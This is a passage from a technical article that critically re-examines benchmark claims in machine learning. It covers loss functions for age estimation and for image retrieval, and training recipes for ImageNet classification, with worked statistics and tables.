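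The evidence on alignment is much weaker. Its effect on AgeDB is 0.09 years, no larger than the spread between loss functions, although the paper's abstract lists alignment among the factors that matter more than the choice of method. Cropping also had a small effect here, unlike in the 2018 facial-landmark experiments. The table omits a fourth backbone, the vision transformer ViT-B-16, which had an error of 9.07 years. An unsuitable training recipe is probably the cause, because the same architecture does very well with different pretraining, as described below.

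One of these experiments tested the effect of warping each face into polar coordinates before estimating the age, a step in a system for which an earlier team had reported impressive results. The warp by itself raised the error on AgeDB from 5.81 to 5.93 years and brought no real gain elsewhere. Paplhám and Franc conclude that the earlier gain came from the system's pretraining or architecture.

### What the significance test could detect

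Paplhám and Franc used the Friedman test followed by the Nemenyi test to decide whether one method was consistently better than another. Both tests compare each method's average rank over the datasets. On each dataset, the method with the lowest error gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied methods each get the average of their ranks.

The Friedman test asks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With *k* methods and *N* datasets, equally good methods should all have average ranks *R* near (*k* + 1)/2, which is 4.5 for eight methods. The test statistic adds up the squared departures from that value:

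12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × Σ(*R* − (*k* + 1)/2)².

If the statistic is large enough, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs of methods that differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

*q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*)).

The factor *q* allows for the number of pairs of methods. For eight methods at the 5% level, it is 3.03. With six datasets, the square root is √(72/36), or 1.41, so the critical difference is about 4.3 ranks. That is large, since average ranks can only run from 1 to 8. A method that came first on every dataset would not be significantly better than one with an average rank of 5.

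Based on the published errors, cross-entropy has an average rank of 3.5 after IMDB-WIKI pretraining. Even a loss that won on all six datasets would lead it by only about 2.5 ranks, which is too small a lead to be significant under the formula. The lack of a significant result is therefore almost no evidence that the losses are equally good. The small differences between their errors, measured in years, are much better evidence.

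After ImageNet pretraining, cross-entropy has an average rank of 7.0, OR-CNN 2.9 and direct regression 2.2. OR-CNN's gap of 4.1 from cross-entropy falls just short of the critical difference, while direct regression's gap of 4.8 exceeds it. Paplhám and Franc write that no method was significantly better than cross-entropy after pretraining. This is true of the specialised losses, but on these ranks direct regression, the simplest alternative in the study, was significantly better.

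The Nemenyi test is also stricter than necessary for testing whether any method beats cross-entropy. It corrects for comparisons among all 28 pairs of methods, but only seven of those pairs include cross-entropy. A Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, which divides the 5% level by seven, lowers the threshold to about 3.8 ranks, and OR-CNN would then pass. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes several procedures for comparing all pairs that have more power to detect differences than the Nemenyi test.

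In the results from random weights, excluding the unstable unimodal loss leaves seven methods and a critical difference of 3.7 in average rank. SORD had a lower error than cross-entropy on all six datasets, but its lead in average rank fell just short of that threshold, so the improvement was not counted as significant. Ranks also don't reflect the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.36 years on CLAP2016 can count for no more than a lead of 0.03 years on MORPH.

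Paplhám and Franc also tested each network on the datasets it had not trained on, and again found no loss significantly better than cross-entropy. Errors were far larger on these datasets. A cross-entropy network trained on MORPH had an error of 2.81 years on new people from MORPH and 9.66 years on AgeDB. About 80% of the MORPH photographs show African American people, and the photographs were taken under standardised conditions, so the collection has little variety. A gain of a few hundredths of a year on MORPH is therefore a poor guide to performance on other photographs.

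### The choice not to tune the specialised losses

Paplhám and Franc ran the specialised losses with the settings from the original papers and did not tune them on the validation set. They argue that a real improvement in the loss should help across a broad range of settings, and that their comparison shows the results a user would get without tuning.

The argument would be stronger if the study had tried a broad range of settings for each loss instead of a single configuration. Four of the six losses came from papers that used VGG-16, so settings that worked there may not suit ResNet-50 with different pretraining and cropping. This doesn't put cross-entropy at a disadvantage because it has no settings of its own, but DLDL needs a width for its bell curve and the mean-variance loss needs weights for its penalties. The unimodal loss had an error of 37.41 years on CACD2000 when trained from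 random weights, which may be due to the loss itself or to the one configuration tried.

This is the reverse of the usual fault, which is an untuned baseline. The re-test is good evidence that the published settings do not give a large advantage on a well-pretrained ResNet-50, but it cannot rule out a modest advantage with tuning. The next section covers a study that tuned every loss it compared.

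### Better features and a simple last stage

Because pretraining had such a large effect, Paplhám and Franc then tried a model with much more of it. FaRL is a ViT-B-16 pretrained on 50 million captioned face images to match images with their captions and to fill in hidden patches. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a small network on top, with two layers of 512 units and a cross-entropy loss.

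FaRL reduced the error from the best ResNet-50's 4.13 years to 3.38 on CLAP2016, and from 4.36 to 3.87 on UTKFace. It was also slightly ahead on AgeDB and AFAD and tied for first on CACD2000. On MORPH it came last, with an error of 3.04 years, compared with 3.01 for a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with cross-entropy. Paplhám and Franc suggest that MORPH photographs look very different from the web images FaRL learned from, and that its frozen features could not adapt. They report a significant improvement over the other methods, but the ranks across the six datasets support that claim only against direct regression. With nine methods, average ranks must differ by at least 4.9 to be significant, and FaRL's last place on MORPH worsens its average to 2.7.

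An even simpler last stage can work with strong features. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, fitted a linear regression to features from frozen networks. Their best networks came from CLIP, which trains a network to match photographs with captions. For each network and dataset, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and chose the one with the best validation score. With stored features, each experiment took one or two minutes.

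| Method on UTKFace, ages 21 to 60 | MAE in years |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on CLIP features | 4.25 |
| Two-layer network on CLIP features | 4.10 |
| MiVOLO, a transformer that uses face and body | 4.23 |
| Ranking adapter for CLIP (Yu and colleagues) | 3.83 |

Linear regression's average error is 0.02 years higher than that of MiVOLO, a purpose-built system, but 0.42 years higher than that of the best specialised method, a ranking adapter. On Adience, which has eight age groups instead of exact ages, its average error was 0.48 groups, compared with 0.36 for the adapter. Sonthalia and colleagues took the rival scores from other papers, and they warn that differences in architecture and training data make some comparisons unfair. The narrow age range also means that these errors can't be compared with the UTKFace results in the re-test.

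The method's performance depends heavily on the backbone. On UTKFace, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true order of ages (1 is perfect) was 0.63 with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 0.82 with the best CLIP networks. CLIP features appear to contain a direction that roughly corresponds to age. On Adience, Sonthalia and colleagues found such a direction from two photographs, one from each end of the age range, by subtracting one photograph's features from the other's. Ordering the test faces along that direction gave a correlation of about 0.75.

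Small differences on UTKFace are hard to interpret because of how its ages were labeled. According to Paplhám and Franc, an earlier age-estimation network called DEX produced the labels, and people then checked them. A low error therefore partly measures agreement with DEX. In AgeDB, AFAD and CACD2000, the label is the year of the photograph minus the year of birth, so two people born a day apart, on 31 December and 1 January, can have labels a year apart.

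### New ordinal losses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept looking for better losses since the re-test, and some of the newer evidence is stronger than the earlier evidence. In *Improving Deep Regression with Tightness*, Zhang, Yan and Yao (2025) ran every method ten times with a ResNet-50 on AgeDB-DIR, a version of AgeDB whose test set is balanced by age. Their method makes the network predict the same age eight times and adds a term that keeps photographs of similar ages close together in the feature space. It reduced the error from 7.80 years (standard deviation 0.12 across runs) to 7.28 years (standard deviation 0.05).

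A gain of 0.52 years is far too large to come from random variation between seeds. Part of it may come from test-set feedback, because the study's main settings are the ones that had the lowest errors in its published comparison. But most of the alternative settings still beat the baseline, so this can hardly explain the whole gain. The larger limitation is that the result shows only that the added term improves this baseline, not whether it would help a network with strong face pretraining, where the earlier losses lost most of their advantage.

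*Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) adds a simpler penalty to cross-entropy. The penalty is the sum of *p* × ((*j* − *y*)/7)² over eight age groups, where *p* is the predicted probability of group *j* and *y* is the true group. It equals 0.02 when all the probability is one group away from the truth and 0.51 when it is five groups away. The share of predictions within one group of the truth rose in every configuration, reaching 95.2% for whole faces. The share of exactly correct predictions rose in most configurations but not all, as one would expect from a penalty aimed at large errors.

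*Contrastive Order Learning* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim, which needs more careful examination. Its main table reports the lowest error on four of six age datasets and a tie for lowest on a fifth. The method trains a network on all pairs of photographs in a batch. The loss pulls the features of two faces together with weight 1/*d*² and pushes them apart with weight *d*², where *d* is the age difference (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). To estimate an age, the method averages the ages of the most similar training photographs.

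On AgeDB-DIR, that table gives an error of 5.15 years for the new loss and 6.14 for Rank-N-Contrast, an earlier loss of the same family. The new system uses a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer, while 6.14 is exactly the score the paper elsewhere gives for Rank-N-Contrast with ResNet-50. When Lee and colleagues used the same transformer for both losses, the error was 5.15 for the new loss and 5.19 for Rank-N-Contrast, so the change of backbone accounts for about 95% of the apparent lead.

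On another dataset, CLAP2015, they compared several losses with the same backbone, training procedure and prediction method. The new loss had an error of 2.46 years, against 2.53 for Rank-N-Contrast. That gap of about 26 days is more than three times the standard deviation of Rank-N-Contrast across five seeds, so it is probably not just luck. But the paper also varied four settings separately, and 2.46 was the lowest error in each test, while other reasonable values mostly gave 2.47 to 2.50. If the team chose the settings by these scores, a good part of the gap comes from tuning on the test set. The comparison also leaves out plain cross-entropy and direct regression, so it does not measure how much any of these losses improves on a simple baseline with the same features.

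Identity leakage may affect the paper's record-low error of 1.96 years on MORPH. Lee and colleagues split 5,492 photographs 8 to 2 into training and test sets, and they do not mention keeping all of a person's photographs in the same set. Their system estimates each age on MORPH from the four most similar training photographs. If the training set contains other photographs of the person being tested, some of those four may well show that person, possibly at the same age.

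## Image retrieval and the comparison of loss functions

Image retrieval means searching a database for the images most similar to a query image, as when a shopping app finds products that resemble a photograph. The usual approach, metric learning, trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 coordinates, so that similar images have embeddings close together. The search then returns the images whose embeddings are nearest to the query's.

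Researchers train and test these networks on different classes. CUB200, for example, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 100 species used for training and the other 100 for testing. A retrieved photograph is correct if it shows the same species as the query. The two other standard benchmarks are Cars196, with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and Stanford Online Products (SOP), with 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products.

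Published accuracy on these benchmarks rose steeply in the late 2010s, and many papers credited a new loss function. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, compared 13 losses and concluded that the real improvements had been "marginal at best". They tuned every loss before comparing it, which Paplhám and Franc did not do in their re-test of age-estimation losses.

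### How the losses work

The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, works on pairs of images. If *d*ₚ is the distance between two images of the same class and *d*ₙ the distance between two images of different classes, the loss is

[*d*ₚ − *m*₁]₊ + [*m*₂ − *d*ₙ]₊,

where [*x*]₊ means *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the margins *m*₁ and *m*₂ are 0.3 and 0.5. Two photographs of the same species at a distance of 0.4 add 0.1 to the loss, so training pulls them together. Two photographs of different species at a distance of 0.45 add 0.05, so training pushes them apart. Once they are more than 0.5 apart, they add nothing.

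These thresholds are the same for every class, although some classes vary much more than others. The triplet loss avoids this by using only relative distances. It takes an anchor image, a positive image of the same class and a negative image of another class:

[*d*ₐₚ − *d*ₐₙ + *m*]₊.

Here *d*ₐₚ is the distance from the anchor to the positive and *d*ₐₙ is the distance from the anchor to the negative. With a margin *m* of 0.1, a positive at distance 0.6 and a negative at distance 0.65 give a loss of 0.05. The loss falls to zero once the negative is at least 0.1 further from the anchor than the positive is.

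A batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, contains 2,688 such triplets. Most of them soon satisfy the margin and no longer contribute to training. Many systems therefore use mining, a rule for choosing which pairs or triplets to train on.

Other losses treat the task as classification. The model learns one vector for each training class, and the loss rewards embeddings that point in the same direction as the vector for their class. After training, the system discards the class vectors and keeps the embeddings. The simplest version, normalised softmax, is cross-entropy with every class vector scaled to length one. CosFace and ArcFace, which come from face recognition, also require the correct class to score higher than the others by a margin.

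### Scoring with MAP@R

Most papers report Recall@1, also called Precision@1, which is the share of queries whose nearest image is correct. It ignores every result after the first. Musgrave and colleagues preferred mean average precision at R (MAP@R), where *R* is the number of images in the database that belong to the query's class. For each query, the calculation uses the *R* nearest results. At each position *i* with a correct result, it takes the share of correct results among the first *i*. It then adds these shares and divides by *R*.

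Suppose *R* is 10 and only the first and tenth results are correct. The share of results so far that are correct is 1/1 at position 1 and 2/10 at position 10. These add up to 1.2, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 12%. If the two correct results are in positions 1 and 2, the score is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. If all ten are correct, it is 100%. Precision@1 is 100% in all three cases.

### Faults in the earlier comparisons

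One fault was the choice of backbone. Musgrave and colleagues measured Recall@1 for three backbones with ImageNet pretraining and no training for retrieval:

| Benchmark | GoogleNet | ResNet-50 | BN-Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Cars196 | 33.9 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| SOP | 45.2 | 52.9 | 50.7 |

A team that uses BN-Inception and compares its results with published GoogleNet figures has a ten-point advantage on CUB200 from the backbone alone. The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists seven papers from 2017 to 2019 that used a better backbone than most or all of their competitors without making this clear. Some papers also used longer embeddings than their competitors, which tends to raise accuracy.

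Other advantages appeared only in the code. Four papers describe a simple random crop of the training images, but their code also varies the size and shape of the crop, which helps to prevent overfitting. The code for one of them, the 2019 paper on multi-similarity loss, also freezes the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale features inside the network. The paper does not mention this step, which improved the result on CUB200 by two points according to a comment in the code.

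None of the papers the supplement examines used a validation set or reported confidence intervals. Most teams relied on test-set feedback and published the best test accuracy their network reached during training.

The baselines were also weak. A 2016 paper that introduced the lifted structure loss reported a Precision@1 for the contrastive loss of 26.4% on CUB200, 21.7% on Cars196 and 42% on SOP. Four later papers repeated these figures, though one left out Cars196. Another set of low scores, including 27.2% on CUB200, appeared in three more papers. GoogleNet reaches 41.1% on CUB200 without metric learning. Embedding sizes may differ, but a baseline that scores 15 points below its starting point should have raised suspicion.

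Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low numbers to the 2016 implementation. From a batch of *N* images, it used only *N*/2 pairs for the contrastive loss and *N*/3 triplets for the triplet loss. With 32 images, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, while the best margins in the re-test were 0.10 on CUB200, 0.12 on Cars196 and 0.05 on SOP. The re-test scales all embeddings to length one, so no distance can exceed 2, and a margin of 1 would require the non-matching image to be farther away than the matching one by half the maximum distance.

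Many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over such contrastive-loss baselines. One team that ran the baseline itself, for a 2019 paper on a method called HORDE, got 55% on CUB200 and 72.2% on Cars196.

### The re-test and its results

Musgrave and colleagues trained every method with the same BN-Inception backbone, image augmentation, optimizer, batch size of 32 and embedding size of 128. They tuned only each loss's own settings, such as its margins, and the learning rate of any weights inside the loss.

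The tuning used four-fold cross-validation. The training classes were divided into four groups, and a network was trained on three and validated on the fourth, with each group serving once as the validation set. As in the real test, the network was therefore scored on classes it had not seen in training. The settings for each method and dataset were chosen through 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. With four training runs per round, 14 methods (the 13 losses, plus one of them combined with its own mining rule) and three datasets, the search took 8,400 training runs.

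They then repeated the training ten times with the best settings. Each repetition produced four networks, one for each choice of validation group. The main score is the Precision@1 of the four networks' embeddings joined into a single embedding of 512 numbers. The table gives this score in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals, for seven of the losses.

| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
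| Contrastive (2006) | 68.13 ± 0.31 | 81.78 ± 0.43 | 73.12 ± 0.20 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.24 ± 0.26 | 79.13 ± 0.42 | 72.65 ± 0.28 |
| Normalised softmax (2017) | 65.65 ± 0.30 | 83.16 ± 0.25 | 75.67 ± 0.17 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.32 ± 0.32 | 85.52 ± 0.24 | 75.79 ± 0.14 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.50 ± 0.25 | 85.44 ± 0.28 | 76.20 ± 0.27 |
| Multi-similarity (2019) | 65.04 ± 0.28 | 85.14 ± 0.29 | 74.50 ± 0.24 |
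| SoftTriple (2019) | 67.27 ± 0.39 | 84.49 ± 0.26 | 76.12 ± 0.17 |

"Marginal at best" fairly describes the results on CUB200, where the contrastive loss has the highest Precision@1 of all 14 methods. CosFace has a higher MAP@R than the contrastive loss (26.70 versus 26.53), but the difference is well within the confidence intervals.

On the other two datasets the phrase is too strong. CosFace leads the contrastive loss by 3.74 points on Cars196, with about a fifth fewer wrong first results. ArcFace leads it by 3.08 points on SOP, with about 11% fewer. Both leads are many times wider than the confidence intervals, so luck in the final training runs cannot explain them. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its abstract and describes the newer losses as marginally better than the classic ones and sometimes on par with them. The gains over more than a decade are real, but far smaller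 than the published claims.

The results also suggest that most of the gain on SOP came from using a classification loss. All five classification losses beat all nine methods based on pairs or triplets. Normalised softmax, the plainest of the five, beat the contrastive loss by 2.55 points, compared with 3.08 for ArcFace, so ArcFace's margin added only about half a point. On Cars196, normalised softmax accounts for a smaller share of the gain, 1.38 of CosFace's 3.74 points.

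The confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in the search for settings. Each loss had one search per dataset, and all ten final runs used the settings that search found. If a search missed good settings, the ten runs would have similar scores that were all too low.

### The concurrent study

*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) retested recent methods under the conditions of older papers and found that they performed very differently. At about the same time as Musgrave's team, Roth, Milbich and colleagues compared 14 losses in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020). They used ResNet-50, trained each method five times, and chose its settings with small searches around the published values. Musgrave and colleagues object that this study did not address test-set feedback.

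The table gives mean Recall@1 in per cent. Standard deviations across runs were mostly below 0.5 points.

| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 61.50 | 75.78 | 73.21 |
| Triplet, random choice of triplets | 58.48 | 70.63 | 67.86 |
| Triplet, distance-weighted mining | 62.87 | 79.13 | 77.39 |
| ArcFace | 62.67 | 79.16 | 77.71 |
| Margin loss | 63.09 | 79.86 | 78.43 |
| Triplet, distance-weighted mining and regulariser | 63.28 | 81.17 | 77.33 |

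Roth and colleagues concluded that the losses perform much more similarly than the literature suggests, especially on CUB200 and Cars196. The two triplet rows without the regulariser use the same formula, but distance-weighted mining, which picks negatives at a wide range of distances from the anchor, scores 8.5 points higher than random triplets on Cars196 and 9.5 higher on SOP. This brings the triplet loss level with ArcFace. A paper that used random triplets for its baseline could therefore report a large gain for a new loss even if the loss itself was no better.

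Both re-tests found that published gains were inflated, but their results differ on which losses are best. The margin loss is a variant of the contrastive loss that learns its distance threshold during training. It was among the best methods on SOP in Roth's study but scored 70.99% in Musgrave's, the lowest of 14 methods. The studies used different backbones, mining, optimizers and learning rates, any of which could explain the discrepancy. A ranking of losses from one training recipe may not hold under another, even if the comparison is careful.

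Roth and colleagues also found an addition that clearly helped on one dataset. Training leads a network to keep only the features that separate the training classes, but new classes may differ in other ways. The losses that preserved more variety in the embeddings tended to score higher on the test classes. To encourage variety, the team occasionally swapped the positive and the negative, so that the loss pushed images of the same class apart. On Cars196 this raised the contrastive loss's score from 75.78% to 81.06%, a larger gain than switching to any other loss in the table. It added two points to the triplet loss's score on Cars196 and nothing on SOP.

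### Objections to the small batch and fixed settings

Pairs and triplets come from within a batch, so a small batch offers few difficult examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, call this an intrinsic limit of training in small batches. They found that embeddings change slowly during training, so those from earlier batches can be reused as extra examples. Classification losses depend less on batch size because they compare each image with the learned vectors of all classes. Musgrave's batch size of 32 may therefore have lowered the scores of the contrastive and triplet losses.

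In the supplement, the team defends using small batches because they require less compute, but acknowledges that large batches should in theory help these losses. They also repeated the comparison on CUB200 with batches of 256 and got roughly the same results, except that the FastAP loss caught up with the rest. However, CUB200 is the dataset on which the classic losses had the smallest gap to close. In Roth's experiments, batch size mattered most on SOP, where the team did not repeat the comparison with larger batches.

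Batch size also varied in the original papers. According to *Learning with Memory-based Virtual Classes for Deep Metric Learning* (2021), the multi-similarity loss achieved its best published scores with batches of 80 on CUB200 and 1,000 on SOP.

The other objection is that one learning rate, one optimizer and one embedding size cannot suit every loss. The team replies that, in theory, changing these settings has no reason to favour a particular method, and that searching over them as well would have been unmanageable. The limited budget is a reasonable justification for fixing the settings, but it doesn't show that they affect all losses equally. Roth and colleagues found that with ResNet-50 the losses performed differently at small embedding sizes and their results converged at 512 dimensions, so the common choice of 128 disadvantages some of them.

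Musgrave returned to these questions five years later in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025). The team used a modern backbone, DINOv2, which is a vision transformer pretrained without labels. They tried 34 losses, searched for a good learning rate for each, and studied the best 12 in detail on CUB200, Cars196, SOP and iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs. They trained each configuration with three seeds and used a validation set to decide when to stop.

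On CUB200 and Cars196, the choice of loss made little difference and the results were noisy. Classification losses worked well even with very small batches, while pair and triplet losses improved as batches grew and overtook them at about 256 to 512 images. At a batch size of 256, pair and triplet losses did better on SOP, and classification losses did better on iNaturalist. Musgrave's 2020 study had found classification losses ahead on SOP at a batch size of 32. The two studies also used different backbones, but the reversal on SOP is what we would expect if the objection about small batches were right.

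Berton and colleagues also found that classification losses need two learning rates. The best rate was about one millionth for the backbone and about 1 for the class vectors. Using one millionth for both often lowered MAP@R by more than 10%. The 2020 re-test had tuned the class vectors' rate separately. A comparison that used the same rate for both would have made these losses look far worse than they are.

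### Newer losses under the same protocol

Some later teams adopted Musgrave's protocol. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021), for example, includes results with settings chosen without feedback from the test set. The clearest evidence of progress comes from *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024).

The contrastive loss pulls two images of the same class together more strongly the farther apart they are. Bhatnagar and Ahuja's method does the reverse beyond a small radius, where the pull between two images at distance *d* is proportional to 1/*d*^(*α*+1). With *α* = 3, doubling the distance makes the pull 16 times weaker. A mislabelled or very unusual photograph therefore has little influence on the rest of its class. The method also learns several proxies for each class, points that stand in for images outside the current batch.

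The table compares Precision@1 under Musgrave's protocol. The contrastive scores match those from 2020. Proxy Anchor and HIST were published after the losses for the re-test were chosen.

| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 68.1 | 81.8 |
| Proxy Anchor | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| HIST | 69.6 | 87.7 |
| Potential field | 70.1 | 88.4 |

Proxy Anchor's published scores with the same backbone were 68.4 on CUB200 and 86.1 on Cars196, but under the stricter protocol it falls below the contrastive loss on CUB200 and leads it by only 1.5 points on Cars196. The potential-field loss still leads the contrastive loss by 2.0 points on CUB200 and by 6.6 on Cars196, where it makes about a third fewer errors, so progress on Cars196 is no longer marginal. Musgrave's team had no stake in any of the older losses and gave each of them 50 rounds of tuning, so a neglected baseline is unlikely to explain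 the lead.

Bhatnagar and Ahuja also tested whether the weakening pull causes the gain. They gave the contrastive loss the same proxies and kept everything else the same, so the two systems differed only in how the forces change with distance. With ResNet-50 under the conventional protocol, the potential-field loss scored 5.1 points higher on CUB200, 7.5 on Cars196 and 3.5 on SOP. This is much better evidence about cause than a comparison with published scores.

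With a small vision transformer, the new loss beat the best published rival by 2.1 to 3.2 points on the three datasets, but that comparison did not include a contrastive baseline. On CUB200, the choice of backbone matters far more than any of these losses. The transformer reached 83.1% with no retrieval training, while the best ResNet-50 reached 73.4% after training with the new loss. Berton and colleagues also found that DINOv2 did about as well on CUB200 without fine-tuning as with it. On Cars196, however, training raised the small transformer's score from 47.8% to 91.5%.

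Poor settings can distort a comparison of losses even when the backbone is strong. In *Variance & Greediness*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared seven losses on five datasets by training a small network on top of a frozen vision transformer. Four of the losses came first on at least one dataset. The contrastive loss led on CUB200 with a Recall@1 of 51.4%, while ArcFace reached only 29.7%. They report no spread across runs. Their training and test sets also differ in size from those in the usual retrieval benchmarks, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

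ArcFace's poor result is probably weak evidence about the loss itself. On three of the five datasets, its embeddings had collapsed: those of the same class were practically identical, and those of different classes were almost as close together. Zeng and colleagues warn that these measurements should be interpreted with care. They report one learning rate, 0.0001, for all their models. If they also used it for ArcFace's class vectors, it was about 10,000 times lower than the rate that worked best for Berton and colleagues.

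## ImageNet classification and the effect of training recipes

On the retrieval benchmarks, an unsuitable learning rate could make a good loss function look bad. Training settings can also distort comparisons of whole architectures, and most of those comparisons use ImageNet. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network gives the correct class the highest score. Most papers use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the test set.

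### ResNet-50 with a modern recipe

Papers on newer architectures often use ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, as the baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the network unchanged and looked for the best way to train it.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | 75.3 |
| Default in the PyTorch software library | 90 | 76.1 |
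| Recipe from DeiT, a vision-transformer paper | 300 | 78.4 |
| Best earlier recipe | 400 | 79.5 |
| New, short | 100 | 78.1 |
| New, medium | 300 | 79.8 |
| New, long | 600 | 80.4 |

The long recipe scores 4.3 points higher than the PyTorch recipe. Under the old recipes, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, added only 2.2 points. Longer training explains only part of the gain. The short recipe trains on images of 160 by 160 pixels instead of 224 by 224, so it processes little more than half as many pixels as the PyTorch recipe, but it still scores 2 points higher.

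All three new recipes use stronger data augmentation. RandAugment distorts each image at random, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The recipes also replace cross-entropy, which makes the class probabilities add up to one, with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The model can then assign a high probability to both "dog" and "boat" when an image blends the two.

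No single ingredient accounts for the gain. The medium recipe reached 79.85% accuracy, but only 79.31% at best with ordinary cross-entropy. Lowering the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, and several other changes reduced it by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Most of these tests used one random seed, and accuracy varies by about 0.1 points between seeds, so the evidence for the whole recipe is much stronger than the evidence for each part. Wightman and colleagues also compared their settings on the same validation images used for the final score, which is a form of test-set feedback. Results on new images, described below, suggest that this did little harm.

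### Splitting a gain into recipe and architecture

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) raised the accuracy of a deeper network, ResNet-200, from 79.0% to 83.4%. They chose settings on a held-out 2% of the training images and averaged each result over two runs. They added one change at a time, so their results show how much of the gain came from the recipe.

| Change, added to those above | Accuracy in % | Difference |
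|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, 90 epochs | 79.0 | |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3 | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs | 78.8 | −0.5 |
| Averaging the weights during training | 79.1 | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (less than full certainty in the target) | 80.4 | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers in training) | 80.6 | +0.2 |
| RandAugment | 81.0 | +0.4 |
| Dropout (switching off random features in training) | 80.7 | −0.3 |
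| Smaller weight decay (the pull of weights towards zero) | 82.2 | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (rescaling of feature channels) | 82.9 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D (changes to the early and downsampling layers) | 83.4 | +0.5 |

The first eight changes are to the training recipe and add 3.2 points, while the last two are to the architecture and add 1.2. The recipe accounts for 73% of the 4.4-point gain. Comparing the final network with the published ResNet-200 score and mentioning only the two architectural changes would make their effect look almost four times as large as measured.

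The individual rows are less reliable than this total because the changes interact. Longer training makes the network overfit and lowers accuracy unless more regularisation is added. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, so reducing it helps only when other forms are present. In a ResNet-50, reducing it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point without other regularisation but raised it by 0.5 with RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout. The architectural changes could also have accounted for a larger or smaller share of the total if they had been added first, but Bello and colleagues did not report that order.

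With new rules for choosing depth and image size as well, the improved ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's TPU chips. EfficientNets were among the leading convolutional networks of the time. (Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, apply the same small filters all over an image.)

Architecture accounted for a larger share of the improvement in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). Liu's team first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those used for vision transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then kept the recipe fixed and copied design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions. They did not use attention, which transformers use to combine information from different patches. An early form of the resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 81.4%, slightly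 higher than Swin-T, a transformer that requires a similar amount of computation.

By that count, the recipe contributed 2.7 points and the architecture 2.6. But ResNet-50 reaches 79.8%, also in 300 epochs, with the recipe that Wightman's team tuned for it. That reduces the new architecture's lead to 1.6 points, although a recipe tuned for ConvNeXt might widen it again.

### A plain vision transformer

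Transformers have benefited from better recipes too. Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) showed in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* that a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, can do well when trained on ImageNet alone with a few minor changes, rather than the sophisticated regularisation many researchers thought it needed. They added mild RandAugment and Mixup and cut the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024. They also changed the network to average the features of all patches instead of collecting information in a special extra token, and to use a fixed code for each patch's position instead of a learned one.

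| ViT-S/16, accuracy in % | 90 epochs | 150 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Original plus RandAugment and Mixup | 71.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| All changes | 76.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| All except RandAugment and Mixup | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| All except the smaller batch | 74.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| All except averaging over patches | 75.0 | 76.9 | 78.2 |
| All except fixed position codes | 75.0 | 78.0 | 79.6 |

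Going from 90 to 300 epochs added 3.5 points with augmentation, but longer training added almost nothing without it. The table also shows how much the order of changes can affect their measured gains. At 300 epochs, augmentation added 9.0 points to the original set-up, but removing it from the final one lowered accuracy by only 6.3 points.

The DeiT recipe, which also uses CutMix, stochastic depth and several other additions, had trained a transformer of this size to 79.8% in 300 epochs. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists 79.7% for its own baseline. A better-tuned recipe from Wightman's team reached 80.4%, so the additions may still add a few tenths of a point. Beyer and colleagues set aside 1% of the training images for choosing settings, so tuning on the test set is unlikely to explain their result.

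### Why equal training has no single meaning

Training every architecture in the same way may not settle such comparisons. Wightman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a similar number of weights. They put significant effort into a recipe for each, with the same number of epochs and batch size, then trained both networks with both recipes.

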